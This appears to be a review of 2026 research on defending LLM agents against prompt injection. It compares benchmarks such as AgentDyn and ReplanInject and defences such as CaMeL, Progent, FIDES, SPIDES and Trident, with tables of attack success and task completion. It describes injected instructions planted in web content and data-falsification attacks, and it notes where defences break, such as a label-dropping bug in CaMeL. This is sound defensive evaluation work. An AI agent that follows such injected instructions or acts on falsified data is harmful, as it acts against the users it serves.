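Li and colleagues released AgentDyn in February 2026 because they thought existing benchmarks did not test defences hard enough. An agent can plan most AgentDojo tasks from the request alone, and AgentDojo's emails and web pages contain few helpful instructions. A defence can therefore hold the agent to its first plan, or discard every instruction the agent finds, and still score well.

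AgentDyn has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and typically involve three applications. Every task includes at least one third-party instruction that the agent needs to follow. For example, this may be an instruction on GitHub to download the latest changes before uploading new ones, or a friend's email asking for a new light bulb. Pairing each task with every attack goal in its setting gives 560 attack cases. Injections appear only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a web page's advertising banner.

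Li and colleagues tested ten defences. These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a trained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
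| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Hides tools the request doesn't seem to need | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Program written in advance, with labels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
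| Progent | A model writes tool permissions and updates them during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plan made in advance, with a checker that can allow changes | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

With only 60 tasks, each figure in the "no attack" column has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points, so the apparent improvement from prompt sandwiching may be due to chance. The larger differences are clear. Every defence that kept successful attacks below 5 percent reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o completed by more than two-fifths. Spotlighting worked much better with Claude Sonnet 3.5, where it cut successful attacks from 11.9 to 3.8 percent and left task completion almost unchanged.

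Li and colleagues consider training the most practical of these approaches, because Meta SecAlign combined a fairly low attack rate with normal usefulness. But Meta SecAlign completed 55 percent of the tasks, while the original Llama model completed only 10 percent. Resistance training is unlikely to explain that increase, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training itself reduced usefulness.

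### Why fixed plans and filters lose so much

CaMeL gets stuck at any step that its program doesn't cover, and Tool Filter has a similar problem. If the task is to buy something, Tool Filter may hide the email tool at the start, and the agent can't continue when the shop emails it a code.

Progent can change its permissions during a task, but it has to choose them for 33 tools on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and its mistakes accumulate. A hypothetical policy that allows the right call 90 percent of the time at each step would allow every right call in a 3.5-step task about 69 percent of the time, but in a 7.1-step task only about 47 percent of the time.

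The filters fail because they can't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. ProtectAI and PIGuard block so much ordinary content that the agent can hardly work even without an attack. PromptGuard2 mostly lets harmless pages through, but when it detects an injection, it discards the tool's entire output, including whatever the user needed, so its completion rate falls from 60.0 to 20.8 percent under attack.

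A fixed program might still be able to do some of these tasks, even though CaMeL scored zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks suited to each agent, sorts AgentDyn's 60 requests by how much they leave open. Only 12 leave the choice of action open, while 30 leave just the details open and 18 are fully specified. For many of the latter 48, the planner may mainly lack knowledge of how the website works, which a developer could supply. *AutoDojo* did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting.

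AgentDyn's attacks are also weak against newer models, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7 percent of the tasks, and only 0.9 percent of attacks succeeded. Adding DRIFT cut task completion to 28.3 percent and successful attacks to 0.2 percent. That looks like a very poor trade-off against such weak attacks, but the defence could be more useful against stronger ones. An attack that Li and colleagues adapted to the scenarios succeeded against the undefended model 3.0 percent of the time, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

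### When attackers falsify data

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate depended heavily on the type of attack. They tested GPT-5.2 on 96 AgentDojo tasks. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0.2 percent of the time without any added defence, while attacks that falsified the data the agent relied on succeeded 49.1 percent of the time.

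| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | False-data attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 36.5% | 0% |

CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. CaMeL's normal mode let through 23.1 percent of the attacks. Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming error that dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, so the design's guarantee did not hold in the software.

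### SPIDES

In October 2026, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, reported a much smaller loss. SPIDES applies labels like those in FIDES to an agent that uses a web browser. This is harder than labelling the results of an email tool, because a single page can mix a shop's own text with strangers' reviews and the user's card details. A click may also do anything from opening a menu to deleting an account. SPIDES works as follows:

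1. The user lists the websites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the parts of their pages. A shop might label its prices as trusted, its customers' reviews as untrusted, and the user's saved card as readable only by the user and the shop. Everything on other websites counts as untrusted and public.
2. The agent receives a text outline of the page, with any untrusted or private parts hidden in variables. As in FIDES, it can pass these to a quarantined model or open them and taint the conversation.
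3. Before each action, software checks the labels. Clicking or submitting a form on a trusted site might use the user's account, so the software allows it only if nothing untrusted could have influenced it. For typing text, or for any action on an untrusted site, it is enough that the site may see the data involved.
4. If an action breaks these rules, the software asks the user to approve it.

The last step lets SPIDES handle data-dependent tasks. Suppose a user wants to buy headphones if the latest review is favorable. The agent opens the review and then has to ask the user before clicking "buy". The version of FIDES described earlier would have refused.

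Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites that they had built and labelled themselves. Of the 56 tasks, 15 were data-dependent.

| Model | 15 data-dependent tasks, no defence | 15 data-dependent tasks, SPIDES | 41 other tasks, no defence | 41 other tasks, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 97.3% | 83.9% | 69.8% |
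| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.3% | 92.0% | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.3% | 94.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 84.9% | 77.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because its provider's safety filters sometimes blocked it from reading passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid these from the model.

The completion rates of 92.0 to 98.7 percent come from only 15 tasks, so one task is worth nearly 7 points. A simulated user also approved every request in these runs. Across all 56 tasks, SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task. The data-dependent tasks may also have been easy. All 15 used what Zverev and colleagues call a "negative fixture", which presumably means the condition in the request wasn't met. If so, the right response after reading may often have been to do nothing more, which no policy forbids.

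No attack succeeded against SPIDES in 56 attack scenarios. In 50 of them, the attacker inserted instructions. To make these tests severe, the researchers assumed that any injection that reached the main model took it over completely, and they replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's. Without a defence, 58.0 to 97.6 percent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

Only six scenarios altered data instead, and in these the models ran normally, without the worst-case assumption. None of these attacks succeeded, but if the six scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 39 percent. The scenarios do show that SPIDES improves on UCM, an earlier browser defence that also hides untrusted text but lets the main model act on restricted answers about it. UCM stopped all the inserted instructions but let through 43.3 to 63.3 percent of the attacks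 that altered data.

The simulated user is the weakest part of the evidence. This user approved everything when there was no attack, and rejected any request that an attacker had influenced. No real user could do both if a false review looked just like an honest one, because the user, like the agent, could not tell them apart. Anthropic's study of approval requests found that real users also miss attacks they could have caught.

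### Why the results disagree

The same defence can look excellent or useless depending on the test. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured CaMeL on a sample of AgentDojo tasks, and *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran CaMeL and Progent on AgentDyn. Their figures can be set beside those from three other studies.

| Study | Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL | Progent |
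|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trident* | AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 76.3% |
| Choi and colleagues | AgentDojo | GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 36.5% (strict) | 81.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | AgentDojo sample | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 30.0% | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The benchmark makes the biggest difference. Progent costs the agent little on AgentDojo, for which its developers wrote policies, and nearly everything on AgentDyn.

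Results also vary a lot within AgentDojo. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026), CaMeL's developers originally reported that 77 percent of the tasks were completed with CaMeL and 84 percent without it. Later studies used other models and sometimes stricter rules. Choi and colleagues, for example, extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user.

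Some differences may come from faults in how researchers rebuilt each other's systems. When Wang and colleagues ran Progent with an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, 510 of 560 attacks succeeded, compared with 180 with no defence. A set of tool permissions shouldn't make an agent nearly three times as easy to attack. *INFUSE* (2026) also tested versions of CaMeL and Progent and found that neither clearly reduced successful attacks, but it limits that conclusion to its own adaptations for command-line agents.

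Studies also differ in the kind of usefulness they report. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which describes a monitor for injections, reports that its system completed 48.3 percent of AgentDyn tasks when there was no attack and that no attacks succeeded. When Wang and colleagues tested the same monitor with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 38 percent of tasks without an attack but only 9.5 percent under attack, so an attacker who couldn't steer the agent could still keep it from finishing tasks.

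### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would test every defence on the same tasks, with the same model, tools and measure of success. Researchers would put equal effort into writing each defence's policies for those tasks. Attackers would get the same number of attempts against each defence and could adapt their attacks to it. Researchers would report completion rates with and without attacks, the number of approvals, and the harm done by successful attacks.

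Completion rates matter because an agent that fails at its tasks is also hard to attack. Chen and colleagues combined four defences and found that no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 tasks. A simpler pair of defences completed 77.5 percent and let through 0.4 percent of attacks. When the researchers designed attacks for each combination, the success rate was 8.0 percent against both, so the four-defence agent had apparently looked safer mainly because it completed so few tasks.

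Aljumaily and colleagues tested every kind of defence against the same attackers, using the same test of success, and scored the harm from 0 to 10. In a simulation where the attacker fully controlled the model, a simple list of permitted tools let at least one attack succeed in 92 percent of cases, with an average harm of 7.08. Strict limits tied to the user's task reduced the success rate to 23 percent. They reduced the average harm to 0.69, because the remaining attacks could do only minor damage, such as writing a false report. The study covers only 13 tasks, and most of its results depend on assumed rates of model and human error.

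Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the software around an agent while they kept the model and benchmark fixed. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the version they selected cut the rate of successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 50.4 to 3.0 percent, and the agent completed 28 of the 60 tasks, compared with 27 before. With Qwen3.5-35B, the same software cut the rate from 32.1 to 0.9 percent. An agent can therefore resist these particular attacks and remain useful on AgentDyn's tasks. But the software was developed using the same 60 tasks, and it isn't guaranteed to stop other attacks.

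### The closest comparison so far

*Trident*, from November 2026, contains the closest thing to a fair test of the designs with guarantees. It introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks in which the agent must read untrusted content. In 22 tasks, the user names the action, but the agent needs the content to check a condition or make a choice. In 18, the agent needs the content to decide which actions to take, and in three, the user just says something like "do what this email says". The other two don't depend on the content. Every system faced the same attacks.

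| Defence | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks succeeding, GPT-4.1 | Attacks succeeding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, every request approved | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Trident, every request approved | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

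With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES's task completion rate rose from 3.3 percent to 75.2 percent when a simulated user approved everything. This increase probably explains much of the gap between SPIDES's results and those of CaMeL on AgentDyn. With the same model, FIDES asked for 1.46 approvals per run and Trident asked for 1.18. When each could get only one approval, their completion rates were close, at 54.7 percent for FIDES and 57.3 percent for Trident.

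If the user rejected every request that named the attacker's target, no attack succeeded against either system. A real user would fall somewhere between rejecting all of those requests and approving everything. Progent completed 35.4 percent of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 55.7 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its permissions can change in response to what the agent reads. Depending on the model, between 5.8 and 11.9 percent of attacks on it succeeded without the user seeing a request that named the target.

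*Trident* still favors its own design in some ways. Its developers wrote the benchmark, and they gave CaMeL and Progent policies written for AgentDojo. They also set Trident's limits on untrusted influence so high that the agent never reached them. The results therefore don't show how well Trident works with tight limits. The models were old enough for simple attacks to work, but the developers also tried a stronger attacker that adapted to each defence separately. Its best attack against Trident succeeded 10.0 percent of the time when the user approved everything.

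Across the four models tested, 175 attacks succeeded against Trident in the main experiment, all in runs where the user approved everything. 148 of them were on tasks where the content determines what the agent should do. In those tasks, the attacker's request looks like another job the user wanted done.
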